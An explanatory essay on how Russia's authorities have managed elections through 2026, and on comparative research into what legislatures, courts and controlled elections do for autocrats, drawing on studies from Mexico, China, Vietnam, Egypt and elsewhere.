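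## The history of Russia's managed elections and the methods they used

Singapore counts its votes honestly, and the ruling party still wins. Russia's authorities control who can run against them far more strictly than Singapore's do, yet independent monitors keep reporting large-scale fraud. Why would officials falsify an election after excluding the candidates who might have won?

### Seven links in a chain

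*The Menu of Manipulation* (Schedler 2002) describes a democratic election as a chain of seven links and lists the ways a ruler can break each one.

| Link | What it requires | How rulers break it |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Voters fill the offices that hold power | Reserve the top offices, or take important policies away from elected officials |
| Free supply | Citizens can form parties and stand for office | Ban, jail or disqualify opponents, or split them |
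| Free demand | Voters can find out about the choices | Censor and repress, or keep opponents off television and short of money |
| Inclusion | All adults can vote | Exclude groups by law, or through registration rules and altered voter rolls |
| Insulation | Voters choose without outside pressure | Threaten voters or buy their votes |
| Integrity | Officials count honestly and weigh votes equally | Falsify the count, or write rules that turn few votes into many seats |
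| Irreversibility | The winners take office and govern | Overrule the winners or remove them |

One broken link is enough to make an election undemocratic, because the later links depend on the earlier ones. If the government has picked all the candidates, an honest count only shows which of its candidates voters prefer. Schedler compares this to multiplying by zero. If each of the seven links is scored from 0 to 1, an election with six perfect scores and one zero has an average of 0.86 but a product of zero.

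The comparison fails if we take it too literally. Seven links that each score 0.9 multiply to only 0.48, and Schedler accepts that no country meets all seven conditions perfectly. He therefore counts only a gross violation as a break, and observers have to judge which violations are gross.

A ruler who needs to break only one link can choose the easiest. Interfering early usually takes less effort and attracts less attention. A few lawyers and one court can remove a party before the election, so that there are no votes for it that could later be found missing. National fraud takes thousands of officials, any of whom may talk or be filmed. Cancelling the result is the most visible method, and Schedler notes that a ruler who does so has moved from electoral to plain authoritarianism. An exception to this pattern is taking the vote away from a whole group, which comes early but is so conspicuous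 that even very repressive regimes now grant universal suffrage.

A ruler who interferes early has to guess which opponents will become popular, whereas one who waits for the count knows exactly how many votes he is short.

Mexico's PRI changed its methods as reforms took away the old ones. In Schedler's account, it used fraud to hold back the opposition in the early 1980s, then relied on its advantage in money and media coverage. When that advantage shrank, local bosses tried intimidation and vote buying, mostly without success. Schedler did not know whether other regimes would follow the same order. Russia's regime did not, and instead tightened control over candidates and kept falsifying votes.

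### A ruling party and its licensed rivals

In the 1999 parliamentary election, Russia's officials split between two blocs. The Kremlin backed Unity, while the mayor of Moscow and several powerful governors led Fatherland–All Russia. The two merged in 2001 to form United Russia, which left ambitious governors no rival party of officials to join. From 2005 the president nominated the governors, whom voters had previously elected. This broke Schedler's first link in the regions, since voters there no longer filled the most powerful office.

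The Kremlin also kept tolerated parties, which Russians call the "systemic opposition". They register legally, hold seats and stay within the Kremlin's limits. The largest are the Communist Party and the nationalist Liberal Democratic Party (LDPR). A Just Russia joined them in 2006 and New People in 2020.

Much of this was the work of consultants whom Russians call "political technologists". Andrew Wilson's book *Virtual Politics* (2005) describes how they invented parties, paid for spoiler candidates and staged conflicts for television. Rodina ("Motherland"), a nationalist bloc that appeared a few months before the 2003 election, is a well-known example. Its backers in the Kremlin wanted it to take votes from the Communists.

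Running lookalike candidates is a cruder version of the same idea. In St Petersburg in 2021, Boris Vishnevsky of the liberal party Yabloko ran against two other men called Boris Vishnevsky. Both had recently changed their names and had beards like his in their official photographs. The trick takes few resources and works even if the count is honest, but it can confuse only some voters, so it is useful mainly in close races.

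Putin was popular in these years and incomes were rising, so United Russia could probably have won fair elections, but officials still cheated. Sz. Bíró reports an estimate in *Oroszországi választások, avagy a háború megtette hatását* that fraud added about eight percentage points to the party's result in 2007. He argues that without them the party would have had a majority but not the two-thirds it needed to change the constitution. Few people protested, partly because most never saw the evidence of fraud and partly because they were content.

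The table gives United Russia's official results. The seat totals are from The Insider's *«Единая Россия» получила рекордные 349 мест в Госдуме* (2026), and the numbers of parties and blocs on the ballot are from Teslova's *Russia's election commission removes Yabloko party from State Duma federal ballot* (2026).

| Election | Parties on the ballot | United Russia's share of the party vote | United Russia's seats (of 450) |
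|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 23 | 37.6% | 223 |
| 2007 | 11 | 64.3% | 315 |
| 2011 | 7 | 49.3% | 238 |
| 2016 | 14 | 54.2% | 343 |
| 2021 | 14 | 49.8% | 324 |
| 2026 | 10 | 58% | 349 |

The electoral rules explain some of the jumps in United Russia's seat count. In 2007 and 2011 parties won all 450 seats in proportion to their national vote. In the other years half the seats came from single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, however small his share. That is why United Russia gained 105 seats between 2011 and 2016 although its share of the vote rose only five points. In 2021 it won 86 more seats than in 2011 with about the same share of the vote.

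### The protests of 2011–12

In December 2011 United Russia won just under half the vote, and videos of ballot stuffing spread online. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Moscow, in the largest protests since the early 1990s. This time many voters had seen the fraud for themselves, and the slow recovery from the financial crisis had left them less content than they had been in 2007.

The government punished some of its critics and made concessions to others. It prosecuted demonstrators, raised the fines for unauthorised protests and made foreign-funded campaign groups register as "foreign agents". It also cut the membership a party needed for registration from 40,000 to 500 and let voters elect governors again. However, candidates for governor now needed signatures from local councillors, most of whom belonged to United Russia. The new parties were little threat to the government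 because they were small and mostly divided the protest vote.

The ruling party won a bigger majority in the 2016 election, with much less trouble. The Moscow Times' *Authoritarianism by Stealth* (2016) described it as the same result by gentler means, with no prospect of street protests. It called this approach the "Volodin Spring", after Vyacheslav Volodin, the Kremlin official who had helped design it and who later became speaker of the Duma.

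The Kremlin seems to have learned from the 2011 protests that interfering late in an election was dangerous, and to have shifted its efforts to earlier stages. But restoring single-member districts would have made sense even without the protests, because United Russia's share of the party vote had fallen by 15 points.

### Online voting and the end of independent monitoring

Online voting made late interference much less risky. According to Vedomosti's *Количество заявок на ДЭГ возросло в 1,5 раза за пять лет* (2026), 10,200 people used it in its first trial in 2019. In the 2021 Duma election, 2.5 million people in seven regions voted online, including about half of Moscow's voters. The jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had urged his supporters to vote for the candidate, often a Communist, with the best chance of beating United Russia. In several Moscow districts, these candidates led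 on paper ballots but lost when officials added the online votes.

Nobody could settle the dispute with a recount because there were no paper ballots. A few people with access to a server could alter online votes. Such fraud would take little effort and be hard to detect, but it would not show that officials across the country obey the ruler.

Online voting also helps employers check on their staff. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described it as a promising tool for the authorities, who could verify whether people had voted and probably how.

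After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government dismantled most of what remained of independent politics. Nearly all independent media now work from exile. The election-monitoring movement Golos closed in July 2025, after a court sentenced its co-chair, Grigory Melkonyants, to five years in prison. Russian Election Monitor's *Russia's CEC reappointed* says the formal pretext was a speech he gave at a Central Election Commission session at the chair's invitation. The commission has since built up a network of substitute monitoring bodies.

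Fewer people were willing to stand in 2026 than in 2021. Parties nominated 27% fewer lists, and the number of district candidates fell by a quarter, according to Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026). The number of self-nominated candidates more than halved. Some candidates later dropped out because of fines for "extremism" or criminal charges of discrediting the army.

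### The removal of Yabloko

Russia held its first wartime Duma election on 18–20 September 2026. The election commission had at first allowed Yabloko to run, presumably because the party looked harmless. It had won 1.34% of the vote in 2021 and last entered the Duma in 1999. Its 40-word programme called for a ceasefire and a life without fear, making it the only party on the national ballot that openly opposed the war.

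Within weeks, videos supporting Yabloko were spreading on TikTok. Finiarel (2026) reports in *A useful ritual* that one Kremlin-friendly pollster showed the party's support rising from 1% in July to 4% in early August. The state pollster VTsIOM publishes only a combined figure for small parties, which rose from about 4% in mid-July to 12.7% on 9 August and fell back to 4.1% after Yabloko left the ballot. Finiarel attributes the 8.6-point difference to Yabloko, which would have put it well above the 5% a party needs for list seats. The first pollster's 4% was below that threshold, although support was still growing.

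On 10 August the Supreme Court cancelled Yabloko's registration. Rodina and the Prosecutor General's Office had brought the case together. The legal grounds were foreign funding and breaches of the law on extremism, according to Teslova (2026) in *Top court bars only Russian opposition party from parliamentary elections*. Yabloko's chairman told the court that the party had sold some foreign shares, as the law required, and that its other foreign money was 16,900 roubles (about $200) from Russians living abroad.

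The hearing lasted about seven hours, and much of it concerned copyright, according to Sega's *Единствената опозиционна партия бе отстранена от изборите в Русия* (2026). The plaintiffs objected to a photograph of sunflowers on Yabloko's website and to a line from a Soviet song. Yabloko produced a licence for the photograph. Rodina also complained about a picture of Hiroshima after the atomic bomb, but its representative admitted he did not know who had taken it.

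The court kept to the forms of a trial, with evidence, argument and a right of appeal. Yabloko appealed and lost on 17 August. A week after the first ruling, another court sentenced the party's deputy chair, Lev Shlosberg, to 11 years in prison.

### Observers, online votes and official results

Russia did not invite observers from the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to the State Duma election. This was the third national vote in a row that the OSCE could not observe, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia shuts out OSCE election watchdog, defying democratic pledges*. The election commission chose its own foreign guests, who included 1,126 observers and experts from 133 countries, according to RT's *На выборах в Госдуму будут работать 1126 наблюдателей из 133 стран* (2026).

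Accounts of how officials treated Russian observers differ widely. IPS Journal's *Stagnation by design* (2026) says that polling stations turned away about 1,500 observers from the Communist Party and Yabloko on the first day alone. Vedomosti's *Памфилова* (2026) reports that the commission's chair, Ella Pamfilova, said courts had removed 15. Both statements can be true, because observers who were never let in would not be among those removed by courts. An expert in Vedomosti's *Эксперт* (2026) said that 0.3% of polling stations had refused observers. Russia has had over 90,000 polling stations at recent national elections, so about 300 stations would have had to turn away an average of five observers each to reach 1,500. That average seems too high, so the expert's figure is probably too low.

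Even observers admitted to polling stations could see only part of the vote. Smolyakova (2026), in *Linear Russia*, points out that ballot boxes were unattended overnight during three days of voting and that district candidates could not watch the live video from polling stations. Twelve regions, six of them in occupied Ukraine, also had two weeks of early voting. Together, the twelve had about 18 million voters.

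Online voting was available in 33 regions, and the Central Election Commission counted 7 million online voters, according to Mironov (2026), in *Центризбирком России утвердил результаты выборов в Думу*. That is about one vote in ten. Half of those registered on the federal platform, which serves every region except Moscow, had voted by 12:15 on the first of the three days. The analyst Ivan Shukshin told reporters that this gave grounds to suspect pressure from employers but did not prove it, according to The Insider's *Более половины записавшихся на ДЭГ проголосовали в первый день* (2026).

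More direct evidence of pressure comes from workplaces and schools. Managers at state companies and institutions appointed middle-ranking staff as "mobilisers", each responsible for the turnout of a small group of colleagues. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma election delivered record turnout and a landslide* (2026) quotes an employee of a Moscow institution who saw the names of non-voters appear in a staff group chat. He did not know how the managers had found out. In Yakutsk, teachers had to report every two hours which of their pupils' parents had voted.

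Official turnout was 59.8%, up from 51.7% in 2021. The vote shares below come from Smolyakova, and the seat counts come from Xinhua's *Russia's ruling party retains "constitutional majority" in State Duma* (2026).

| Party | Share of the party vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| United Russia | 58% | 349 |
| Communist Party | 13.67% | 37 |
| LDPR | 8.96% | 23 |
| New People | 7.91% | 19 |
| A Just Russia | 5.1% | 17 |
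| Rodina | Under 2% | 1 |
| Independents | – | 4 |

Finiarel reports that United Russia had agreed with the tolerated parties in advance on how to divide the districts, and that it ran no candidate in 16 of the 225. It won all 209 that it contested.

### Why fraud continued after the exclusions

Most of the evidence of fraud in 2026 so far comes from exiled journalists, election monitors and opposition politicians, who disagree about the scale of the fraud. The Insider reports one estimate that United Russia's real share was about 34%. It would still have been the largest party with that share, and there is little reason to think anyone could have overtaken it, according to IPS Journal.

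The Kremlin wanted particular numbers as well as a victory. A deputy governor told Meduza that officials had asked him for turnout of 50% "plus a decent margin". They also set a target for United Russia's share of the vote, lowered it when the party's ratings fell, and raised it again after Putin joined the campaign. Karmo Tüür, an Estonian specialist on Russian politics, argues in ERR News' *Expert* that the result had to be higher than in the last parliamentary election and lower than in the last presidential one.

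Banning opponents does little to help meet such targets and can make them harder to reach. Voters whose party is off the ballot have less reason to turn out, and those who do may choose any party other than United Russia. In the online vote outside Moscow, New People got 15.4% and United Russia 49.1%, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's rigged election gives Putin a mandate for all-out war* (2026). New People, though controlled by the Kremlin, did about twice as well there as it did nationally. Employers apparently found it easier to make people vote than to make them vote for United Russia. The figures also suggest that, at least outside Moscow, whoever inflated United Russia's result did so mainly with paper ballots.

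The tolerated parties had to get their share too. A Just Russia was still below the 5% threshold with more than 95% of returns in, but crossed it within a few hours. Smolyakova found a polling station in St Petersburg where the party had 80.8% of the vote, while most neighbouring stations recorded around 3%. If A Just Russia had missed the threshold, the ruling party, United Russia, would have received about seven more list seats. If officials did rescue A Just Russia, they presumably did so because the plan for the new Duma included it.

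Local officials may also have delivered higher turnout than anyone asked for. Official turnout ranged from 36% in the Irkutsk region to 94% in Chechnya. A strategist who works with the Kremlin told Meduza that turnout just above 50% "wouldn't have hurt anyone" and would have brought fewer complaints. This fits the herd model, in which officials falsify results because they expect other officials to do the same. However, the strategist has an interest in blaming the excess on others.

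Dmitry Gudkov, an exiled opposition politician, thinks the excess was deliberate. He told the Kyiv Independent that the authorities wanted to show that campaigning for anti-war candidates could make no difference. Simpser's theory of excessive fraud would predict something similar. The number of seats gives this view some support, because the Kremlin has no obvious need for a two-thirds majority when it had already rewritten the constitution in 2020.

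Keeping United Russia in power therefore took less effort than producing 58% of the vote on 60% turnout. One lawsuit removed Yabloko, and a private agreement settled the districts. The vote share and turnout required supervisors in workplaces across the country, weeks of early voting and a great deal of falsification. Nobody has published a figure for what this cost. Carnegie had warned in February that the system for getting people to the polls was breaking down. The record turnout seems to contradict this, unless officials added fictitious votes to make up for people who stayed at home.

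Managing elections also deprived the authorities of information. After years of elections from which they had learned little about opposition to the war, they misjudged Yabloko and had to remove it publicly in the middle of the campaign. They learned of the danger in time, but from opinion polls.

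## Comparative studies of what legislatures and courts do for an autocrat

Few autocrats do without a court or a parliament, even though a ruler who can remove a rival party and share out districts before the vote, as Russia's did in 2026, seems to gain little from either. Political scientists have two main theories of what a legislature does for an autocrat. One is that the ruler uses seats and policy concessions to buy off opponents outside the regime. The other is that regular meetings let the ruler's allies check that he is keeping his bargain with them.

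### Concessions to outsiders

A ruler has to worry about rivals within the ruling elite and about groups outside it. Gandhi and Przeworski (2007), in *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, argue that he deals with the insiders through a small body such as a royal council, a junta or a politburo, but may need a legislature to deal with the outsiders.

An autocrat can give an opponent money or a job privately, without a parliament. A policy concession is harder because the two sides have to negotiate it and it then has to become law. In a legislature, they can bargain largely out of public view. The ruler chooses who takes part, and an opponent can make a demand without appearing to rebel. King Hussein of Jordan gave the Muslim Brotherhood influence over education and social policy in return for its cooperation. Edward Gierek, a former leader of communist Poland, said in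 1990 that he had intended to make a quarter of the deputies Catholics to broaden the regime's base.

Legislatures sometimes defy the regimes that control them. Brazil's military government set up one party to support it and another to oppose it, and in 1967–68 the two parties rejected a tax bill, a trade bill and an attempt to prosecute a deputy who had insulted the armed forces. Such defeats are rare, since autocrats get more than 96% of their initiatives through the legislature. But this figure does not measure how much deputies changed the bills before the vote, so they could have won concessions earlier or won none at all.

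To test the theory, Gandhi and Przeworski collected data on authoritarian rulers in 139 countries from 1946 to 1996. They sorted regimes by whether the legislature had no parties, one party, or at least two independent parties, and then predicted which kind each ruler would have. Rulers who relied on mineral exports tended to have fewer parties, presumably because they needed less cooperation from farmers and bankers. Civilian rulers tended to have more parties than generals or kings, who can govern through the army or the royal family. Rulers also allowed more parties if they had inherited them, if earlier leaders had often lost power, and if more of the world was democratic.

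Finally, they compared what each ruler had with what the strength of his opposition seemed to require.

| Parties in the legislature | Rulers | Average years in power |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than the opposition's strength required | 79 | 3.30 |
| As many as it required | 108 | 6.88 |
| More than it required | 166 | 9.36 |

Taken together, the rulers with enough parties lasted 8.38 years on average, about five years longer than those with too few. This may be partly because losing power early keeps a ruler from creating parties. A new ruler needs time to set up a parliament, and one removed by a coup in his second year may count as having too few parties only because he never had the chance to create more. The table also leaves out 116 rulers who were still in power in 1996 or had died in office. Among them the gap is somewhat smaller, at about 12 years against 8.

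The theory also predicts that rulers who match their institutions to the threat will last about equally long, however strong the opposition. Among rulers who did so, those with no parties lasted 6.34 years and those with several lasted 5.28, which roughly fits the prediction, but those with a single party lasted 9.13 years. Gandhi and Przeworski offer several possible reasons for this, such as the single party's reach into unions and sports clubs, but do not settle the question.

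Their data also show that rulers often lose power to people like themselves. Of the 179 military rulers who were replaced, 89 gave way to other soldiers, and 103 of the 187 civilians gave way to other civilian autocrats. Some of these successions were orderly, as in Mexico, but many were not, and winning over outsiders with seats in a legislature would have done little to prevent those.

### A bargain that allies can check

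In the second theory, a ruler promises these insiders a share of power and money, but no court will enforce the promise, and because he governs in secret they cannot easily tell whether he has kept it. Boix and Svolik (2013) argue in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* that parties, legislatures and advisory councils reduce both problems.

For example, using invented numbers, a ruler has promised half of the country's oil income to the generals and governors who support him. Income is 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and half of all years are bad. The allies do not see the accounts, only their own payment, which should be 50 in a good year and 20 in a bad one. In a good year the ruler can therefore claim that the year was bad, pay them 20 and keep 80, which is 30 more than his share.

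If the allies never rebelled after receiving 20, he would cheat in every good year, so they have to rebel after some of the low payments. Suppose a rebellion succeeds half the time and staying in office is worth 300 to him. If they rebel after one low payment in five, cheating gives him a 10% chance of losing 300, which cancels out his gain. If they rebel more often than that, he does better by not cheating.

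But an honest ruler still pays only 20 in a bad year, and his allies cannot tell that payment from a dishonest one. Even if they rebel after only one low payment in five, they risk their lives in a rebellion once every ten years on average, and the ruler falls about once every twenty, although he has never cheated.

Now suppose the allies sit on a council that meets every month and examines the accounts. They can see that a bad year really was bad, so they accept 20 and rebel only if the ruler cheats, never by mistake. He does not cheat, because he would face certain rebellion and an even chance of losing everything. A ruler might therefore want a body that limits him, because he gives up the chance to cheat but gets a safer hold on office.

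The council's power over the ruler depends on its members' ability to rebel. Suppose the ruler builds up a personal guard, so that a rebellion would succeed only 5% of the time. Even if cheating is certain to provoke a rebellion, his average loss is now only 15, which is less than the 30 he gains, so he cheats in front of the council. The council still meets and its accounts are still accurate, but its members cannot stop him. In this example the bargain fails once a rebellion's chance of success drops below 10%. Boix and Svolik conclude more generally that institutions stop working when the ruler's allies can no longer credibly threaten to rebel.

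An observer may therefore be unable to tell a working council from a façade. There are no rebellions under a working council because the ruler is honest, and few under a façade because they would be hopeless. The minutes of their meetings might also look much alike.

In *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Magaloni (2008) argues that sharing power under autocracy is harder than many theories assume, because legislatures and courts cannot easily restrain a ruler who appoints their members. A party can make his promises to share power more believable if it controls who gets political posts, as Mexico's PRI did.

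Paine models a different difficulty, which he calls the "threat-enhancing effect", in which giving allies a share of power can also make them better able to overthrow the ruler. In the example, a council that meets every month would be a convenient place to organise a coup. If that raised a rebellion's chance of success from 50% to 80%, the ruler would be more firmly bound to his promise, but he might also fear that his allies would no longer be satisfied with half. In this model, sharing power does not clearly solve the problem of unenforceable promises.

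### What a seat is worth in China

Both theories assume that people want what a legislature offers. Over 500 deputies in China's National People's Congress, which outsiders often call a rubber stamp, were company chief executives. In *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*, Truex (2014) asked whether their companies gained from their seats. These companies may already have been doing well, so he weighted other Chinese companies to form a comparison group whose finances matched theirs before the Congress of 2008–12 began.

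A seat was worth an extra 1.5 percentage points in annual returns and 3 to 4 points in operating profit margin. These gains came mainly from the reputation the seat gave a company, not necessarily from influence over policy.

The comparison cannot rule out that the Communist Party picked executives whose companies it expected to prosper or meant to help anyway. If the result is right, it shows that seats were valuable as spoils, which supports only half of the co-optation theory. Gandhi and Przeworski think a ruler can hand out spoils without a parliament but needs one to make policy concessions. One possible reason to use seats as spoils anyway is that the state pays nothing for them, since the profit comes from other businesses.

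### An experiment in Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly does more than approve what the Communist Party puts before it. Twice a year its members question ministers over two days, though about 70% of delegates ask nothing. One transport minister resigned after failing to defend his part in a corruption scandal. In June 2010 the assembly rejected the prime minister's plan for a $56 billion high-speed railway, the first time it had voted down a proposal from the prime minister or president.

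Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, tested what happens when the public can see what each delegate does. Publicity should make representatives in a democracy work harder, because voters can remove the lazy ones. But delegates in an authoritarian assembly speak mainly to the leadership, which may welcome frank complaints in private and resent them in public.

The researchers worked with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper. They randomly chose 144 of 462 delegates and gave each a web page. During the session of May and June 2010, the newspaper updated the pages daily with transcripts and a scorecard comparing the number of speeches, questions and criticisms each delegate made with other delegates' figures. It delivered a letter to each of the 144 to make sure they knew about the pages, which drew more than 1.3 million views. No delegate openly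 objected, but only 59 agreed to an interview with the newspaper.

On average, publicity had no effect on how many questions delegates asked or how critical they were. But it made delegates more cautious in provinces where more people had the internet and so could read the pages. With about 8 internet subscriptions per 100 people, the level in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, publicised delegates asked one question fewer than other delegates, and the critical share of their questions fell by 12 percentage points more. They also spoke slightly more in debates on draft laws, where a delegate can show effort without embarrassing a minister.

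At the 2011 election, the publicised delegates were 9.5 percentage points less likely to be candidates again. This is a large difference given that only 166 of the 461 delegates in the analysis were renominated, but it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Voters do not seem to have been responsible, since turnout and the number of spoiled ballots hardly differed in these delegates' districts, and people there reported similar confidence in the assembly.

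Officials apparently rewarded delegates for asking questions when few people noticed, but punished them for it when the public could follow. Delegates with a web page who asked questions were more likely to end up in a district with twice as many candidates as seats, while those without one who asked questions were slightly more likely to get an easy district.

The lack of an average effect and the drop in renominations are the more secure results, because the researchers chose at random which delegates got a web page. Internet access was not randomly assigned across provinces. The average province had fewer than 1.5 subscriptions per 100 people, so the largest estimates depend heavily on delegates from two unusual cities. The researchers allowed for income, population and city status, but Hanoi's delegates may differ in unmeasured ways. Malesky and colleagues call these findings more speculative.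 They also warn that the evidence on punishment comes from the few delegates who kept asking questions, who were not randomly selected. In *Sunshine works*, a World Bank comment on the experiment, Anderson disputes their interpretation.

If their reading is right, it matters a great deal who can observe an authoritarian legislature. In Boix and Svolik's theory, the ruler's allies need to see what the ruler is doing so that they don't rebel by mistake, while in Gandhi and Przeworski's, opponents need privacy because neither side can safely make concessions in public. A foreign donor who pays to put the proceedings online could therefore weaken what little influence the delegates have. But China and Vietnam are both one-party states. A legal opposition party that wants votes has a reason to attack the government in public, so the result may not hold in a parliament like Malaysia's.

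### Courts that are useful because they can say no

Researchers have done less of this kind of testing on courts, and most of the evidence comes from the histories of particular countries. In *Rule by Law* (2008), Tom Ginsburg and Tamir Moustafa list five uses that authoritarian rulers have for courts. Most of these uses require judges who are at least somewhat independent.

| What the ruler uses the court for | Why he cannot simply dictate its rulings |
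|---|---|
| Controlling opponents and pushing them aside | A conviction looks less political if some defendants win |
| Claiming that his rule is lawful | The claim is hollow if the government never loses |
| Disciplining officials and settling disputes between factions | People will not report abuses to a court that always backs officials |
| Attracting trade and investment | Investors want someone who will stop the state from seizing their property |
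| Carrying out unpopular policies | He can blame the judges only if people think they decided |

Singapore's defamation suits are an example of the first use. The fourth explains the origin of Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court, the subject of Moustafa's *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007). President Gamal Abdel Nasser had nationalised much of the economy in the 1950s and 1960s. His successor, Anwar Sadat, wanted private investment, but investors had good reason to doubt promises that the government could later break. In 1979 Sadat set up a court with power to strike down laws and gave its judges a large say in choosing their new colleagues.

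Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court ruled for owners whose property Nasser had taken, and later cleared legal obstacles to selling state companies. The government wanted these rulings because they let it present an unpopular policy as a legal matter. But the court could also overrule the state on elections, and opposition parties and human rights groups began to bring cases. Challenges to the election laws led to parliament being dissolved early in 1987 and 1990. In 2000 the court ruled that judges had to supervise every polling station, and the ruling party's official candidates then won fewer than 40% of the elected seats. The party recovered its majority by taking back members who had run as independents.

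The judges chose carefully where to challenge the government. They did not stop it from trying civilians in military courts, which it used against Islamists. Moustafa argues that this restraint helped the court survive as long as it did, because the government could tolerate other defeats while it kept its most important weapon.

In 2001 President Hosni Mubarak broke with custom and appointed a chief justice from outside the court, who brought in more judges. The court then gave the government much less trouble. In 2007 the government amended the constitution to reduce judges' supervision of elections. More generally, Ginsburg and Moustafa write that rulers can contain courts by relying on judges to restrain themselves, sending political cases to special courts, limiting who may sue, or attacking the lawyers and campaign groups who bring cases.

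For more than twenty years, Egypt's government put up with rulings it disliked from the court Sadat had created to reassure investors. It could have packed the court earlier, but that would have frightened those investors. When the rulings began to threaten its majority, the government regained control without having to abolish the court or suspend the constitution.

### Do the institutions do anything themselves?

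Thomas Pepinsky's essay *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2014) challenges much of this research. If rulers design institutions to suit their circumstances, he argues, the circumstances may explain both the institutions and how long the rulers last. Institutions may also simply reflect the outcome of conflicts between social groups. For example, a ruler with the support of the country's main business families might give them seats in parliament and then stay in power for thirty years, but their support might have kept him there without the seats.

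The objection is a particular problem for Gandhi and Przeworski's study, because its first half shows that rulers' circumstances predict their institutions. The second half tries to address this by looking at rulers who departed from the prediction. If two rulers faced the same threat and one mistakenly allowed no parties, the difference in how long they lasted should show how parties affect a ruler's time in power.

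This reasoning holds only if the departures really were mistakes. Of 354 rulers, only 108 had the institutions they needed given the opposition's strength. Most of the others had more parties than they needed, which Gandhi and Przeworski can explain as caution or a need for cooperation. But the study measures the opposition's strength only indirectly, through indicators such as inherited parties and the number of past leaders, and a ruler may have known that his opponents were weaker or stronger than these indicate. Some of the 79 rulers with too few parties may have been bound to lose power for reasons that do not appear in the data, and some of those with more than enough may have been secure enough to tolerate the extra parties.

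Boix and Svolik give a better answer, because they accept that power matters and still explain how institutions can have an effect. In the oil example, the council ended the mistaken rebellions by changing what the allies knew, without changing how strong the ruler or his allies were. Under their theory, Pepinsky should be right once the ruler has become too strong for his allies to punish, because the council then makes no difference.

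The Vietnamese experiment avoids the problem in another way. The web pages were assigned at random and did not alter the balance of power between the party and the assembly, so that balance cannot explain the fall in renominations. The experiment shows that an institution's rules can affect what happens to the people in it, but not that the assembly keeps the Communist Party in power, the larger claim that Pepinsky doubts.

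Another approach is to study whether a regime survives the loss of its ruler. If a parliament only reflected one man's power, it should be of little use to the regime after his death. Ezrow and Frantz (2011), in *State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships*, found that dictatorships with parties and legislatures were more likely to survive a change of leader. This is some evidence that institutions matter apart from the ruler who controls them, though an elite that was already united might find it easier both to build a party and to agree on a successor.

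Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), reviewing the research on power sharing, still consider institutions fundamental to understanding authoritarian regimes. They count as institutions not only parliaments but also the choice of defence minister, the ethnic make-up of the cabinet and the place of former rebels in the army. This broader definition partly meets Pepinsky's objection, since a general who commands troops has power of his own rather than just a seat. It also suggests looking beyond parliament for limits on a ruler, since a defence minister he cannot safely dismiss may restrain him more than the deputies do.

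## Comparative studies of when controlled elections remove the ruler

In March 1982 Guatemala's military government held a presidential election, and its chosen candidate won as expected. Opponents alleged fraud, protests turned violent, and on 23 March army officers overthrew the government. In July the PRI won the presidential election in neighbouring Mexico with 74.4% of the vote, and it stayed in power for another eighteen years. Knutsen, Nygård and Wig (2017), in *Autocratic Elections*, compare the two cases to introduce the question of whether elections make an authoritarian regime safer.

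Even in Guatemala, the election may not have brought down the regime. The outgoing president had picked the candidate himself, which may already have turned part of the army against him. Because the coup might have happened without the election, Knutsen and colleagues studied a much larger number of regimes.

### The year of the vote

The data cover 259 authoritarian regimes in 115 countries between 1946 and 2008. A regime counts as having broken down when a different group takes power, even if the new rulers are also dictators. The main analysis includes 3,893 country-years and 199 breakdowns. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

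| Kind of year | Share of all years | Share of breakdowns | Chance of breakdown in such a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election for the top executive office | 10% | 35% | about 18% |
| No such election | 90% | 65% | about 4% |
| Any national election | 22% | 50% | about 12% |
| No national election | 78% | 50% | about 3% |

Knutsen and colleagues estimated that a regime was five times as likely to break down in an election year as five years later, even after controlling for income, growth, the regime's age, the size of the army and other factors. The pattern appeared only where more than one party could legally compete. This fits the idea that elections endanger rulers by helping opponents organise, though there were too few one-party elections for a precise comparison.

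Some rulers hold an election because they have already decided to leave. When the researchers excluded these breakdowns, the estimated short-term effect fell by about a third but remained large. A ruler in trouble might also call an election to save himself, and then the trouble would explain both the election and his fall. The researchers therefore used the fact that autocracies tend to hold elections when other autocracies do, partly through imitation and foreign pressure. Elections that they could predict from those in other autocracies, rather than from the ruler's own difficulties, also made breakdown more likely.

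This last test has weaknesses, because other countries' elections only roughly predict when a given ruler will hold one, and unrest can spread across borders along with elections. Knutsen and colleagues accounted for recent regime breakdowns in the region and got similar results. Together, their tests make a good case that elections cause some regimes to fall.

### Whether the danger pays off later

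An election might still be worth the danger if it made the ruler safer afterwards, for example by showing him where his opponents live or by giving his party practice in mobilising supporters. Knutsen and colleagues separated the two effects by assuming that the danger halves every year and the protection halves every eight years. In their basic model, an election *t* years ago changes the log odds of breakdown by

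2.108 × 2^(−*t*) − 0.931 × 2^(−*t*/8).

The first term increases the odds of breakdown and the second reduces them. Raising *e* to the power of the result gives the odds relative to those of a regime that has held no elections, so a value of 2 means that the odds are twice as high. The table shows these values for a ruler who holds an election every five years, which was the average interval according to Good Authority.

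| Years since the election | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 3.24 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.29 |
| Also controlling for region and decade | 2.21 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

In the basic model, a ruler who holds regular elections is at greater risk of losing power over the whole election cycle than one who holds none. When the model controls for region and decade, his risk is slightly lower. In both versions, the risk rises in the election year and falls in later years, but the later drop outweighs the election-year rise only in the version with controls.

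Knutsen and colleagues say the evidence for the later benefit is weaker than that for the danger. A simpler test, based only on whether the regime had held an election in the past five years, showed no clear protection in the basic model, and neither did most of the tests that used other countries' elections. The benefit may also depend on a capable state administration. They cite Merete Seeberg's finding that elections stabilise autocracies only where the state has one.

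A ruler might reduce the risk of removal by making the election date harder to predict. In *Timing Matters*, Nygård (2020) studied whether the regularity of elections affects how stable dictatorships are.

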